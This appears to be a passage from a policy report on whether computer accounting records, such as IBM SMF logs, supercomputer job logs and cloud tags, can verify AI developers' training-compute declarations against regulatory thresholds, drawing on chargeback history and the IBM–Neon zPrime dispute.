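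The accounting records were no longer reliable evidence once the intruder had a system manager's privileges. Stoll writes that the intruder disabled accounting and audit trails "whenever possible", and did so at a university in Bremen before using its network links to reach other countries. The laboratory relied instead on records the intruder could not reach. It captured every keystroke with printers and separate computers attached to the incoming lines, without running software on the attacked machine. A defence contractor's telephone bills, which listed hundreds of short calls to computers around the United States, helped show that the attacks had begun months before the laboratory noticed them.

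Records that no one had falsified also caused problems. The laboratory's system clocks had drifted by several minutes and the clock on its local network by several hours, so the investigators had difficulty matching entries from different logs. Reconciling a developer's job records with a cloud provider's would also require checking for differences between their clocks.

### Who can suppress or change a record

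On z/OS, the systems programmers who install and configure the operating system also control the accounting records. z/OS gives them several documented ways to keep a record from being written, so they don't need to break into the system. The simplest is a configuration file that lists the record types SMF should collect. An operator can also change the selection, or stop recording altogether, while the system is running.

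Installation exits give a site finer control over which records it keeps. The exits described earlier check an account code before a job starts, but others act on the finished SMF record. IBM's *IEFU86* describes an exit that receives each record just before SMF writes it. SMF discards the record if the site's routine returns the value 4 and keeps it otherwise. IBM suggests using the exit to drop a type of record that occurs too often to be worth keeping, but it could also drop every record for one job. IBM documents another exit, IEFACTRT, that can suppress the records SMF writes at the end of a step or job. IBM's *IEFUJP* describes a third that can suppress the record written when a job leaves the system.

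If an IEFU86 routine crashes, SMF normally bypasses it and keeps recording, so a crash tends to preserve records. However, a site may attach several routines to the exit, and SMF discards a record if any one of them returns 4.

Suppression can be unintentional. IBM's *How to determine who suppresses the SMF record?* describes a customer who had just installed a new version of the operating system on a test machine. The networking software displayed a message that it could not record its tuning statistics, with an error code that pointed to a similar exit, IEFU83. The staff had listed the exit in their configuration but believed they had no routine of their own for it. They learned of the problem only through that message.

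A site's own exit routines can also alter records. IBM's *SMFEWTM*, which describes how programs write SMF records, lists error codes for records whose length or header such a routine has damaged. A routine that changed only the account code or the processor time would not trigger either error.

Programs can add records too, if the site has authorised them to use protected system functions. IBM sets aside types 128 to 1151 for records that customers design, and the program writing one must supply the date, the time and a system name, which can be any four characters. IBM reserves the other types, including type 30, for its own products. SMF fills in the date, time and system name for the standard ones, but IBM lists no error code for using a reserved type number. An invented type 30 record would probably have the correct time and a false amount.

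### When records go missing by accident

SMF holds new records briefly in memory before writing them to disk. If the disk files are full or records arrive faster than SMF can write them, the memory fills up and SMF loses data. Broadcom's *Lost SMF Data* states that a site cannot recover the lost records and loses the chargeback revenue that depended on them. It advises sites to copy full files automatically so that SMF always has space.

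z/OS does at least record that a loss occurred. When space becomes available, SMF writes a type 7 record. IBM's *Record type 7 (X'07')* says that it contains the number of records lost and the start and end times of the gap. A type 7 record can also report a different kind of loss, according to BMC's *SMF 7 fields*: records dropped by a filter that protects SMF from a flood of data. An auditor can therefore tell that, for example, 4,000 records are missing between 22:31 and 22:36, but not which jobs they described.

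Type 7 does not offer the same protection against deliberate suppression. IBM defines it as a count of records that SMF lost because its buffers were full, not records that an exit discarded. When an exit suppresses a record, the program that tried to write it receives a code indicating this, but the code may go unnoticed unless the program reports it. To find the missing record, an auditor would have to compare the job's other records, inspect the exit routines or reconcile the totals.

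### What a digital signature proves

z/OS has been able to sign SMF records digitally since version 2.2, introduced in 2015. The system computes a hash, a short value that changes if any part of the data changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check it against the signature. SMF signs blocks of records and chains the signatures together, so a check can reveal a missing block as well as an altered one (Sofia, 2015, *SMF Digital Signatures in z/OS 2.2*).

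SMF stores the signatures in type 2 records, among the data they protect. IBM's *Signing SMF Records* (2015) says that the type 2 records also include the number of records signed and the start and end times. The checking program can therefore detect whether a record has been changed, added or removed, according to IBM's *Signing and validating SMF records*. If someone changed the payroll job's 600 seconds to 60 after SMF had signed the record, validation would fail.

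A signature check can fail even if no one has tampered with the records. *Protecting Your SMF Records with Quantum Safe Signatures*, written by an IBM engineer for the mainframe user group SHARE, includes a sample report of a check that failed because the data ended partway through a signing interval. The site must configure the program that copies the records to keep the signatures, or the copies can't be checked. On newer machines, SMF can add a second signature designed to withstand attack by quantum computers.

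Signing works only if SMF writes to a form of storage called log streams. In *RACF Survey 94* (2019), by the mainframe security firm RSH Consulting, 21 of 41 respondents used log streams on at least some production systems, and only four of those 21 had turned signing on. The survey is small and seven years old, so the shares may be quite different now.

In IBM Ideas Portal's *Signed SMF Records* (2024), a customer complained that checking the signatures meant reading all the data a second time after copying it out of the log stream, and asked IBM to combine the two steps. A reply pointed out that checking records while they are still in the log stream does not show whether someone altered them after they reached the output file. IBM marked the request as not under consideration.

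A valid signature also does not show what happened before SMF signed the record. Exit routines run before signing, so they can discard a record before it is signed or alter one that SMF then signs. SMF would also sign a false record written by an authorised program, or a record that pairs a mistyped account code with the correct processor time.

The site also creates and controls the signing keys. A bank worried about a dishonest employee can give control of the keys to someone who doesn't handle the records. An AI developer that signed its own job records would control both the keys and the records, and could in principle alter the records and sign them again. A regulator could rely on the signatures only if someone other than the developer held the keys, or if the developer had handed over a copy of the signatures before it had a reason to change the records.

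## How closely users' declarations match measured use

A false account code can go unnoticed because z/OS does not measure which department a job serves. An estimated running time is easier to check because the system records the actual time when the job runs. Users enter such an estimate in the JES2 accounting field (the 15 minutes in IBM's example) and when they submit jobs to supercomputer schedulers. Researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of supercomputer estimates with the recorded times.

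### Run times on supercomputers

Many supercomputer schedulers need users' runtime estimates for backfilling, which means starting a small job early in a gap that a larger job cannot use. Suppose a machine has 40 free processors at noon, and the next job in the queue needs 100, which will not be free until two o'clock. The scheduler reserves that time for the large job and searches the queue for jobs that will finish before then. A 40-processor job estimated at 90 minutes can start immediately, but one estimated at three hours has to wait.

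With backfilling, a job with a short runtime estimate starts sooner, but the scheduler kills any job that exceeds its estimate, because an overrun would delay the large job waiting ahead of it. The designers of backfilling expected this to make users estimate accurately.

Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, tested this expectation on the logs of three supercomputers of the same type:

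| Site | Period | Jobs | Used exactly the time requested | Ended within 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell Theory Center | 1996–97 | 79,296 | 6.1% | 23.4% |
| Swedish Royal Institute of Technology | 1996–97 | 28,490 | 12.6% | 32.9% |
| San Diego Supercomputer Center | 1998–2000 | 67,665 | 4.4% | 29.1% |

At each site, the system had killed about 95 per cent or more of the jobs that used exactly the time requested, because they ran out of time, so an exact match usually does not show that the user estimated well. Many of the very short jobs had probably failed on starting. Jobs that ran longer and finished normally were about equally likely to have used any share of their requested time, whether 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

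Mu'alem and Feitelson turn this pattern into a simple model:

requested time = actual time ÷ u

The simple model treats a job's actual time as a random fraction of the time requested, with every fraction between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that a user requested more than k times the actual time is therefore 1/k. Under this model, users requested more than twice the time needed for half of the jobs, and more than ten times for one job in ten. The full model adds corrections for very short jobs and for the roughly 10 per cent of jobs whose estimate was too low.

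The paper attributes the errors to caution. Users cared much more about keeping their jobs running than about helping the scheduler, so their figures were poor estimates but fairly good upper limits.

Some users may have let the system kill their jobs on purpose, because a program that regularly saves its state can resume where it stopped. Mu'alem and Feitelson calculate that this could explain at most about a quarter of the jobs killed at their time limit on the Swedish machine. AI training jobs also resume from saved copies, so one that reaches its limit may have run as its owner planned.

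### The same few answers

Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson found in *Modeling User Runtime Estimates* that about 20 different estimates, mostly round ones such as ten minutes or an hour, covered 90 per cent of jobs, and five covered half. At Cornell, 24 per cent of jobs requested 18 hours, the maximum allowed. The paper suggests that these users did not know how long their jobs would take and chose the maximum to be safe. Habit probably contributed too, since the typical user in the San Diego log had entered only three different values.

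They also found that the earlier model is flawed because it ignores the maximum time a job can request. On a machine with an 18-hour limit, a job that runs for 17 hours must use at least 94 per cent of its requested time, so long jobs look well estimated even when users gave their requests little thought.

Tsafrir and colleagues see no fundamental difference between letting users enter any value and offering them a fixed list, because most users already use only a few values. An engineer choosing from a register of model names could likewise pick the same familiar name every time.

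### Rewards for accuracy

If caution caused most of the error, estimates should improve once users no longer fear having their jobs killed for running over. In *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) removed that threat and offered users a tangible reward for accuracy. About half of the users gave a better estimate, but average accuracy hardly improved.

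The thesis *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing* describes a test of the same kind, in which average inaccuracy fell only from 61 to 57 per cent after the main reason for caution was removed. It rejects the "Padding Hypothesis", its name for the common assumption that users know roughly how long a job will take and add a margin. The test involved users of one supercomputer, so the size of the improvement may not be typical.

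The most likely explanation is that users didn't know how long their jobs would run. *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson) cites evidence that users were quite confident in their estimates and probably could not have done much better. If so, stricter rules or larger rewards would have done little to improve the estimates.

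In simulations based on four supercomputer logs, the scheduler predicted each job's running time by simply averaging the running times of the same user's last two completed jobs. These predictions were more accurate on average than the users' own estimates, in some cases twice as accurate.

Mu'alem and Feitelson had tried something similar and given up. They tried to predict each job's running time from earlier jobs with the same user, program and number of processors, and found such jobs for 72 per cent of 62,630 jobs at Cornell. But 19 per cent of all the predictions were too short, and the scheduler would have killed those jobs. Tsafrir and colleagues avoided the problem by using the prediction only for planning and keeping the user's estimate as the limit at which the scheduler could kill the job.

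A training cluster could fill in tags the same way, by proposing the model name from an engineer's last two jobs. The proposal would usually be right, because people tend to repeat their work. It would be wrong whenever the engineer switched models, and an engineer in a hurry might accept it anyway.

Users also had little reason to think their padding did harm. In Mu'alem and Feitelson's simulations, doubling every estimate shortened average response times by 1 to 11 per cent, depending on the site and the scheduling method. Tsafrir and colleagues later showed that doubling helps by letting short jobs move ahead in the queue, and that it helps even more when the original estimates are accurate. Bad estimates did make scheduling worse, but a user could not have seen this from the outcome of a single job.

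### Memory at Google

Users are similarly cautious when they declare how much memory a job needs. Google's engineers set a memory limit for each job on the company's internal computing system, which may kill a job that exceeds its limit. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes software that sets these limits from measured use.

They measure the error as slack, the part of the limit that a job leaves unused:

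slack = (limit − usage) ÷ limit

A job that uses 4 gigabytes of a 10-gigabyte limit has a slack of 60 per cent. The study uses a figure near the day's peak as the job's usage, so short quiet periods do not count as waste.

The sample covered 20,000 jobs, 5,000 for each of four ways of setting the limit. Jobs with manual limits had an average slack of 60 per cent under strict enforcement and 46 per cent under more lenient enforcement. Jobs with limits set by the two automatic methods averaged 31 and 23 per cent. The paper's abstract compares 23 per cent with 46, which understates the difference because most manual jobs at Google had strict limits.

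Engineers chose whether to use Autopilot, so the groups might have differed in other ways. The researchers also followed 500 jobs that switched to it in the same month. Their average slack fell from 75 per cent in the month before the switch to 20 per cent in the month after, and stayed low. This is stronger evidence that the manual limits caused the waste, although the sample includes only jobs that switched successfully.

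Google already charged teams for the memory they reserved, whether or not they used it. Rzadca and colleagues report that these charges and the company's quotas had "only limited effect", because running out of memory was far worse for a team than reserving too much. Chargeback alone did not make declarations accurate, even though teams were billed for the amount they declared.

Google's solution was to stop relying on users' declarations of memory use, which was possible because the system could measure that use directly. A job's purpose cannot be metered in the same way.

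### Requests on a university AI cluster

Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, found similar errors on a much newer machine, a Princeton University cluster with 319 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of accelerator). They examined 7,399 jobs submitted by 150 users over ten days in autumn 2024. Only about 20 per cent of the requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual time, and 34 per cent of jobs ran until they reached their time limit. Some of those jobs were interactive sessions or saved their progress, so their users may have expected to reach the limit.

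In about 18 per cent of jobs, users also reserved a GPU that stayed idle from start to finish. Most of these jobs finished successfully in less than a minute, so the users had probably requested a GPU by accident or needed one only for a very small task, rather than reserving it as a precaution.

However, the idle jobs accounted for only 2.8 per cent of reserved GPU time, and most of that came from a few jobs that ran for more than eight hours. For a compute total, the share of time matters more than the share of jobs. A tagging rule limited to large jobs would exclude most of these mistakes, but a single wrong tag on a long job could affect the total more than a thousand on short ones.

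Measured use can also be misleading. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a common monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, records whether a GPU is active, not how much of it is in use. A job that keeps only one of a GPU's 108 processing units busy can appear to use 100 per cent of it. A reporting rule would have to specify which measurement to use.

### Job labels at Alibaba

All these comparisons concern quantities. It is harder to test whether a job belongs to the category its user declared, even with detailed records. In 2026 the Chinese technology company Alibaba published records from its GPU clusters that list each job's type, model type, priority and declared duration. These are among the closest public equivalents of a training tag.

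Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, studied 40.1 million execution records. In 52.7 per cent of them, the job received its GPUs but never became ready to compute, for example because its software did not finish loading. A compute total based on the hours that jobs held GPUs would include time when no training happened, so the measured entry should reflect use as well as allocation.

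Zhang and Liao then used nine attributes, including job type and model type, to train a statistical model to predict whether a job would become ready. Given one job that became ready and one that did not, the model ranked the first higher about 82 per cent of the time. In a replay of the records, admitting the most promising jobs first reduced the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready from 43.6 to 27.2 per cent.

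This suggests that the attributes contain useful information, but it does not test whether the labels are true. If a team always entered the wrong model type, the statistical model would learn how that team's jobs behave and could still predict well. Checking the labels would require an independent record of what each job ran.

Labels can also be present but uninformative. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) appears to use the same records to study how far AI clusters could reduce their electricity demand. The field for each job's state contains "Unknown" for almost every active GPU job, so the study had to use measured GPU-hours to decide which jobs were active. The public file does not show that users or software failed to supply the job states, because Alibaba may have more complete values internally.

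Joining the tables was another problem, because the study could match only 47.1 per cent of 77.8 million execution records to information about scheduling delays. This match rate rose sharply around day 108 of a six-month period, just when the delays seemed to change. An analyst who did not check it might have mistaken a change in record-keeping for a change in how the cluster operated. In a shorter period with better coverage, all but about 109 of 252 million GPU-hours matched. A regulator adding up tagged jobs would need to know each month's match rate, because a sudden fall in a developer's total might only mean that some records had lost their tags.

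### Programs, projects and cloud tags

Supercomputer centres want to know which scientific programs their users run, but job names are a poor guide because users can choose almost any name. Software such as XALT records the program file and code libraries that a job loads. XDMoD, a reporting system for computing centres, combines accounting records with measurements of how jobs perform. Both use data recorded by the system, so they can identify jobs that ran a different program from the one their name suggests.

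Program records are less useful for telling projects apart. Two research groups can run the same chemistry program for different grants, and the program file will be identical. An AI developer may likewise use one training program for many models, changing only the data and settings. A record of the program would show that a job was training a model, but not necessarily which one. The Princeton study had a similar limit because it inferred each job's department from the user's group membership, which shows where the user belongs but not what the job was for.

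Companies that rent computing from cloud providers tag servers and storage so that they can divide the bill among teams, and they often track the share of spending that carries a tag. This share does not measure accuracy, because spending under a wrong tag still counts as tagged. An AI developer could similarly report that every training job had a tag even though some of the tags were false.

### Declaring a model and a purpose

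The users in these studies had little to gain from deceiving anyone outside their organisation. Their errors came mostly from caution, habit and not knowing the answer, so the error rates don't show how accurately a developer would report if it wanted to stay below a compute threshold. Supercomputer users asked for too much because asking for too little could destroy their work, but a developer that wants to avoid legal duties would prefer to declare too little. A regulator therefore could not treat the developer's declared total as a safe upper limit.

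Ignorance should cause fewer errors in the model name than it did in run times, because an engineer who starts a large training job normally knows which model it is for. The greater risk is that engineers reuse an old job script out of habit and leave the previous model's name in it, as happens with copied JCL.

A job's declared purpose is more like a requested run time, because it is partly a prediction. A team might start a job as an experiment, get unusually good results and continue training the same weights until they become a product. The label "research" would then be wrong, even though it was honest when the job started. If engineers behave like the Cornell users who requested 18 hours, they will often choose the broadest category that is unlikely to cause trouble. The record would need a way to add a later purpose without erasing the original.

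The run-time studies are most directly relevant to a developer's planned total, which helps determine whether California's 10^26 threshold applies. A developer that planned for 6 × 10^25 operations would believe at the start that the law did not apply, but if the run needed twice as much, it would finish at 1.2 × 10^26. An error that large is probably much less common in frontier training than on a university cluster. In the Princeton study, 95 per cent of jobs requested a single GPU, whereas a frontier run occupies thousands of accelerators for months. Such a run has a budget and a schedule, and its managers would notice long before the end that it would take twice as long as planned.

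## How users and vendors shift work to lower recorded charges

Supercomputer users padded their estimates mostly to protect their compute jobs, not to save money. Chargeback gives departments a financial reason to influence the record, because lower recorded use means a lower bill.

A payroll office that wants to pay less for its monthly job can use less processor time, for example by dropping an unused report. It can also move the job to a cheaper category, such as overnight processing, or charge it to the legal department by entering that department's account code. Only the last method requires a false declaration in the record.

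### Using less

Chargeback was partly meant to make departments use less computing. In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, reported in *Accounting for Automatic Data Processing Costs Needs Improvement* that seven of 26 federal organisations charged no users, nine charged only users outside their own department or agency, and ten charged everyone. Private firms usually did charge. Some told GAO that knowing the costs had led them to cancel or reconsider large investments and drop work of marginal value, and one claimed to have saved more than $1 million. GAO was relying on the firms' own accounts, and they had some reason to think well of a system they had chosen.

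Users may also cut important work to lower their charges. Olson and Ives, in *Chargeback Systems and User Involvement in Information Systems*, expect charged users to give up expensive reports they seldom read, but also to check their input data less or stop updating records online. A department that checks its data less gets a smaller computer bill, but someone else may have to deal with the resulting errors.

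Users need to understand a bill to respond to it sensibly. Olson and Ives cite a study by the management researcher Richard Nolan, who found that charging made managers keenly aware of what computing cost. But only four per cent of the managers he interviewed understood their charges well enough to control them.

An AI developer could respond to a compute threshold by using less compute. For example, it could plan a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^25 and stay below the European threshold while keeping accurate records. If regulators objected, the issue would be the threshold, since better accounting would not change the outcome.

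### Fair and repeatable bills

A site that charges for computing has to convince departments that its bills are fair. *Microeconomics and the Market for Computer Services* (Cotton, 1973) names two basic principles. A bill should be reproducible, meaning the same job costs the same whenever it runs, and equitable, meaning the charge depends only on the resources the job used. Some writers also wanted bills to include demurrage, a charge for resources that a job holds but does not use, such as a reserved tape drive.

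Cotton concludes that no general method meets all these requirements. Jobs that share a machine interfere with each other, so the true cost of running one depends partly on the others. Most sites charged average rates based on a typical past period. These rates made bills repeatable and roughly fair, but they did not reflect changes in the true cost and might not encourage efficient use.

In 1982 the National Bureau of Standards gave federal agencies a looser definition of repeatability in its *Guideline for Developing and Implementing a Charging System for Data Processing Services*. It requires the same charge only if the amount of service and the rate are both unchanged, so a site can charge more during the day than at night. The guideline also calls for auditability, meaning that each charge can be traced to the services behind it, and controllability, meaning that the charge should fall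 predictably when a user makes a program more efficient.

Sites also had to decide which resources to charge for. Anderson and Hyter (1973), in *A Method of Billing Third Generation Computer Users*, call it a common mistake to charge for processor time when a job may make heavier use of memory or of input and output. They designed a combined unit for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, starting from the cost of each component:

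cost per minute of use = monthly cost ÷ (minutes available × share of time in use)

A processor there cost about $6,937 a month and was available for 36,000 minutes. It was busy 30.8 per cent of that time, which gives 63 cents per busy minute. Adding the cost of 16,000 words of memory brought one unit to 64 cents. Anderson and Hyter then worked out how much of every other component the same sum would buy, for example 1,188 printed lines or punched cards. They then raised the price to 76 cents to recover costs that did not belong to any one component.

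Under this method, each department's bill depends on how much the others use. If the processor were used half as much, its cost per minute would double. Anderson and Hyter warn that the high price of a little-used component could discourage people from using it at all.

A bill can also deliberately differ from the measured use. The National Bureau of Standards recommends a free rerun or a credit for the cost when a job fails through no fault of the user. If the payroll job crashed after 400 seconds because of a hardware fault, the office would pay nothing for that time, although the machine had been computing. A regulator who wanted to know how much computation took place would therefore need the meter readings as well as the bills.

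### Cheaper hours and cheaper resources

Sites often want users to move work to a cheaper category. GAO's *Guidelines for Accounting for Automatic Data Processing Costs* (1978) supports higher rates for busy periods and urgent work, and lower rates for work that can wait. A sample bill from the National Bureau of Standards shows how large the difference could be. At its rates, the payroll job's 600 seconds would cost:

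| Period | Priority | Rate per second | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | High | $0.0402 | $24.12 |
| Prime | Normal | $0.0201 | $12.06 |
| Non-prime | High | $0.0120 | $7.20 |
| Non-prime | Normal | $0.0100 | $6.00 |

The payroll office would cut the highest charge by three quarters if it ran the job at night with normal priority. The site would also benefit because it would need less capacity for the busy hours.

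Other changes benefit only the user. GAO warns that when a site bills for detailed measures of use, users may rewrite their programs to exploit quirks in the measurements, without making the programs more efficient or the computer cheaper to run. For example, on a system that charged for processor time but not memory, a programmer could store large tables of results in memory instead of recalculating them. The bill would fall even if the extra memory use kept other jobs waiting.

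One remedy is to combine all the measures into a single unit, as NASA did. According to GAO, this gives users less incentive to shift work to lower charges and less information for doing so. But GAO still ranks it below the alternatives because an artificial unit means little to users, and the National Bureau of Standards advises against it for similar reasons. The details that a single unit hides would help a department exploit the charges, but they would also help it notice mistakes in them.

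GAO prefers to bill for something the user already counts, such as cheques paid. A payroll office billed per cheque can't lower its bill by rewriting its program, and it can easily check the count. This method works best for work that produces the same kind of output every month, so it would be hard to apply to training an AI model.

A site also has to consider which substitutes users will turn to when it charges for a service. For electronic mail and voice messaging, *Chargeback as an Implementation Tactic for Office Communication Systems* recommends avoiding charges based on use and adjusting the charges for substitutes. If each electronic message costs money and telephone calls are free, people will probably make more calls.

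### The zPrime case

IBM and a small software company fought a lawsuit over whether customers could move ordinary mainframe work to a cheaper type of processor. IBM charges for much of its mainframe software according to how much work runs on the standard processors. Work on its specialty processors, the zIIP and the zAAP, does not incur these charges. These processors also cost about a quarter as much to buy, according to The Register's *Neon updates zPrime mainframe accelerator*. IBM introduced them to attract newer kinds of work to the mainframe, such as Java programs.

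In June 2009 Neon Enterprise Software introduced zPrime, a product that let customers run ordinary work on the specialty processors without changing their applications. Neon advertised savings of 20 per cent or more on a customer's annual mainframe hardware and software costs (Taft 2011, *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM*). According to The Register, Neon claimed that a later version could move up to 90 per cent of the work of CICS, IBM's transaction-processing system, and nearly all the work of IBM's DB2 database.

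If zPrime moved 540 of the payroll job's 600 seconds to a specialty processor of the same speed, SMF would correctly record 60 seconds on a standard processor and 540 on a specialty processor. But only the 60 seconds would count towards IBM's usage-based software charges.

IBM warned customers not to use zPrime, and in December 2009 Neon sued IBM in a federal court in Texas, alleging that the warnings were anticompetitive. Burt (2010) reports in *Neon Amends IBM Mainframe Complaint* that Neon later listed at least nine such warnings and said that Federal Express and Experian had decided against zPrime because of threats from IBM. Neon counted more than 50 customers that had expressed interest.

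IBM countersued on 27 January 2010, accusing Neon of violating IBM's copyrights, inducing customers to break their contracts and misleading them about whether IBM allowed the product. According to Burt's *IBM Hits Back At Neon Mainframe Lawsuit*, IBM compared Neon to a technician who takes a fee to rig a cable box so that the customer can watch premium channels without paying.

IBM and Neon disagreed mainly about the contracts. IBM argued that they listed the kinds of work a customer could run on a specialty processor. Neon replied that they contained no such limit, and said it had asked lawyers to check. It also pointed out that the two kinds of processor were nearly identical. That explains why zPrime could work, but it means the price difference rested on IBM's terms, not the hardware's capabilities. The cable comparison was inexact because Neon's customers had bought their specialty processors,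 and the dispute was about what they were entitled to run on them.

IBM could not easily block zPrime. Early versions used z/OS exits, the same general mechanism that sites use to check account codes. According to The Register, IBM could not disable the exits without stopping many other mainframe applications. Version 2.1 of zPrime no longer needed the exits.

The court accepted IBM's reading of the contracts. According to Neon's own announcement, which Taft quotes, the court ruled that customers could run only work "expressly authorized by IBM" on the specialty processors. It also ruled that the contracts prohibited software that let other work run there or circumvented IBM's technical controls.

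Neon settled on 31 May 2011, so close to trial that it had already proposed jury instructions. A permanent injunction required it to withdraw zPrime and end its customers' licences. Once customers had stopped using the product, Neon had to give IBM the source code and destroy its own copies (Vanderford, *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM*, 2011). Neither company paid the other under the settlement, but Neon had to hand over any further licence revenue from zPrime, according to *IBM and Neon Enterprises Settlement* (2011) by Compass Lexecon, which had worked for IBM on the case. Neon also dropped a complaint to European regulators (Burt, *Neon, TurboHercules, T3 Drop EU Complaints Against IBM*, 2011).

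None of these accounts mentions falsified usage records. The companies disagreed about which work belonged in the exempt category, and a more accurate meter would not have resolved the disagreement. IBM's later discount for transactions that start on mobile phones raises a similar question about which work qualifies.

IBM knew about zPrime because Neon advertised it. IBM would probably have had more trouble detecting a similar tool that a customer wrote for its own use, because permitted work can also use specialty processors heavily.

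A developer could do something similar with training compute. Suppose it redesigned the thirty-day training run described earlier, which took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so that one twentieth of the arithmetic went to generating training data with another model. If the developer decided not to count this work, it would report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. It might be wrong about the law, as Neon was about the contracts, and which activities count is a separate dispute. But its meter readings would be accurate, and every job could carry a truthful tag.

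### Charging someone else

When a user enters a false account code, somebody else is charged for the work. GAO warned that without good cost data, agencies could improperly shift costs between appropriations (sums Congress sets aside for particular purposes), so that one programme subsidised another.

Complaints from wrongly billed departments partly correct such errors. The National Bureau of Standards advises sites to encourage these complaints, since an error on one bill may reveal a fault elsewhere in the charging system. If the legal department questions a payroll job on its bill, the site can look up the job's user ID and may find that the clerk who submitted it has miscoded other jobs.

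The correction works only if the department gets a bill, understands it and thinks the error is worth pursuing. Sixteen of the 26 organisations in GAO's audit did not charge their internal users, so a wrong code would have cost those users nothing. Nolan's four per cent suggests that few managers understood their bills, although spotting an unfamiliar job takes less knowledge than controlling the cost of jobs they already know. An error on a $6 payroll job might not be worth pursuing.

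Complaints are also less likely when the cost is spread across many departments. Suppose ten departments each use 100,000 processor seconds a year, and the site has to recover $1 million. The rate is $1 a second, so each department pays $100,000. One department then gets half its work recorded as general overhead. The site can now bill only 950,000 seconds, so it raises the rate to about $1.05.

The department that hid its work pays about $52,600 and saves more than $47,000. The other nine each pay about $5,300 more, but their bills list no unfamiliar jobs, only a slightly higher rate that could have many other causes. Chargeback is therefore much better at exposing work charged to the wrong department than work charged to nobody.

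### Who would complain about missing training compute

Training compute that a developer fails to report is like the work hidden in overhead. A compute threshold is meant to protect the public, but people outside the developer don't receive a bill or see its records. The regulator is in a weaker position than IBM was, because it has no lost revenue to alert it to the problem. Rival developers, cloud providers and the developer's own staff might complain instead.

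Rivals have the clearest motive to report a developer that understates its compute. Avoiding the legal duties saves the developer money and time, and competitors that comply would resent that. They also understand training well enough to notice an implausible claim. But they cannot see the job records, so they would have to infer compute from the model's abilities or the size of the developer's known clusters. Better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less compute, so abilities alone would be weak evidence. A rival might also make a false accusation to cause trouble, or keep quiet because it counts compute in the same lenient way.

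Cloud providers have better evidence because an error in either direction gives one side a reason to object. Providers want payment for every accelerator-hour, and customers don't want to pay for hours they didn't use. The thirty jobs in the example used 7.2 million accelerator-hours. If the developer left two of them out of its report, the reported total would be 6.72 million, and someone who compared it with the provider's invoice would find the gap.

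However, the provider has no financial reason to make that comparison. It has been paid for all the hours and might lose a large customer by reporting a discrepancy. An invoice also would not show whether hours were tagged with the wrong model's name, or cover machines that the developer owns.

Staff are the most likely to know whether a record is false. Several people would probably know about an omission large enough to take a run well below a threshold. Relabelling two jobs might need only one or two people, and colleagues could easily take it for a mistake. An employee who objected would risk their career for no personal gain, so whether staff speak up would depend heavily on legal protection for whistleblowers.

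Another approach is to give people a reason to declare truthfully. Pick and Whinston (1989), in *A Computer Charging Mechanism for Revealing User Preferences within a Large Organization*, observe that most proposals for allocating computer resources assume truthful users. They propose a charge that makes it worthwhile for users to reveal how much they value a given computer configuration. A compute threshold instead gives developers a reason to underreport, since reporting a higher total brings more duties and nothing in return.

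A developer could get some of chargeback's error correction by billing its own teams for accelerator-hours and using the same tag for the bill and the legal report. A team charged for another team's training job would then have a reason to complain, so accidental errors would probably come to light. This would help much less if the developer's managers had ordered the false tag to keep a run's recorded compute below a threshold, because they could reimburse the team for the extra charge and would themselves receive any complaint.

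## How IBM checks usage reports that its customers file

Mainframe customers send IBM a monthly usage statement called the sub-capacity report, which is the closest mainframe parallel to a regulatory filing. IBM uses the report to set software charges, so it has detailed rules on what customers must report and how IBM checks the figures.

### What the customer collects

Without a usage report, the price of much of IBM's mainframe software depends on the capacity of the whole machine, which IBM measures in MSUs, or million service units per hour. Under sub-capacity pricing, the customer pays only for the peak use of the partitions in which the software runs. *Mobile Workload Pricing*, a presentation for IBM Belgium (Wesemael, 2014), gives the example of a machine that can supply 2,000 MSUs but whose use peaks at 1,500, so the customer pays for 1,500.

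To get the lower price, the customer must submit a report every month for each machine, according to IBM's *IPLA Sub-Capacity Overview*. The customer does this using IBM's free Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool, which it runs itself.

The tool reads two types of SMF record. Type 70 shows how much processor capacity each partition used, and type 89 shows which IBM products ran there and when. IBM's *Using the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool* (2024) defines the reporting period as running from the second day of one month through the first day of the next. The customer must submit the report by the ninth, so the January report is due on 9 February. It determines the bill for March.

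### The rolling four-hour average

z/OS continuously averages each partition's use over the previous four hours, so that a short spike does not set the price for a whole month. In one of IBM's examples, hourly use reaches 50 MSUs but the average never exceeds 47. For each hour, the tool adds up the averages of all the partitions in which a product ran. The product's figure for the month is the highest of these hourly totals.

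IBM illustrates this with a machine that has two partitions:

| Hour of the month | Partition A (MSUs) | Partition B (MSUs) | z/OS ran in | DB2 ran in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | A and B | A |
| 2 | 75 | 30 | A and B | A |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | A and B | A |
| 719 | 100 | 30 | A and B | neither |
| 720 | 100 | 10 | A and B | neither |

The figure for z/OS is 130 MSUs, from hour 719. The figure for the DB2 database is 75 MSUs, from hour 2, because DB2 was not running when partition A was busiest. The 75 MSUs include all the work in partition A, not only DB2's. If the payroll job ran there during hour 2, it would add to the DB2 charge even if it never used the database.

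The averaging also makes it harder to hide a busy period. Each type 70 record contains the average as z/OS calculated it at the time, so if the records for a busy hour are missing, the records for the next three hours still reflect it. A training cluster could get similar protection by writing a running total into each record, because later records would then include any hours missing from earlier ones.

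### Missing records and excluded hours

According to IBM's *Getting Started with the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool*, a report is valid for billing only if it covers the entire period for every z/OS system on the machine. However, IBM's *Sub-Capacity for Z Software* describes a routine check that the customer has collected at least 95 per cent of the data. In a 30-day month, a customer could be missing data for 36 of the 720 hours and still pass, even if those were the busiest hours.

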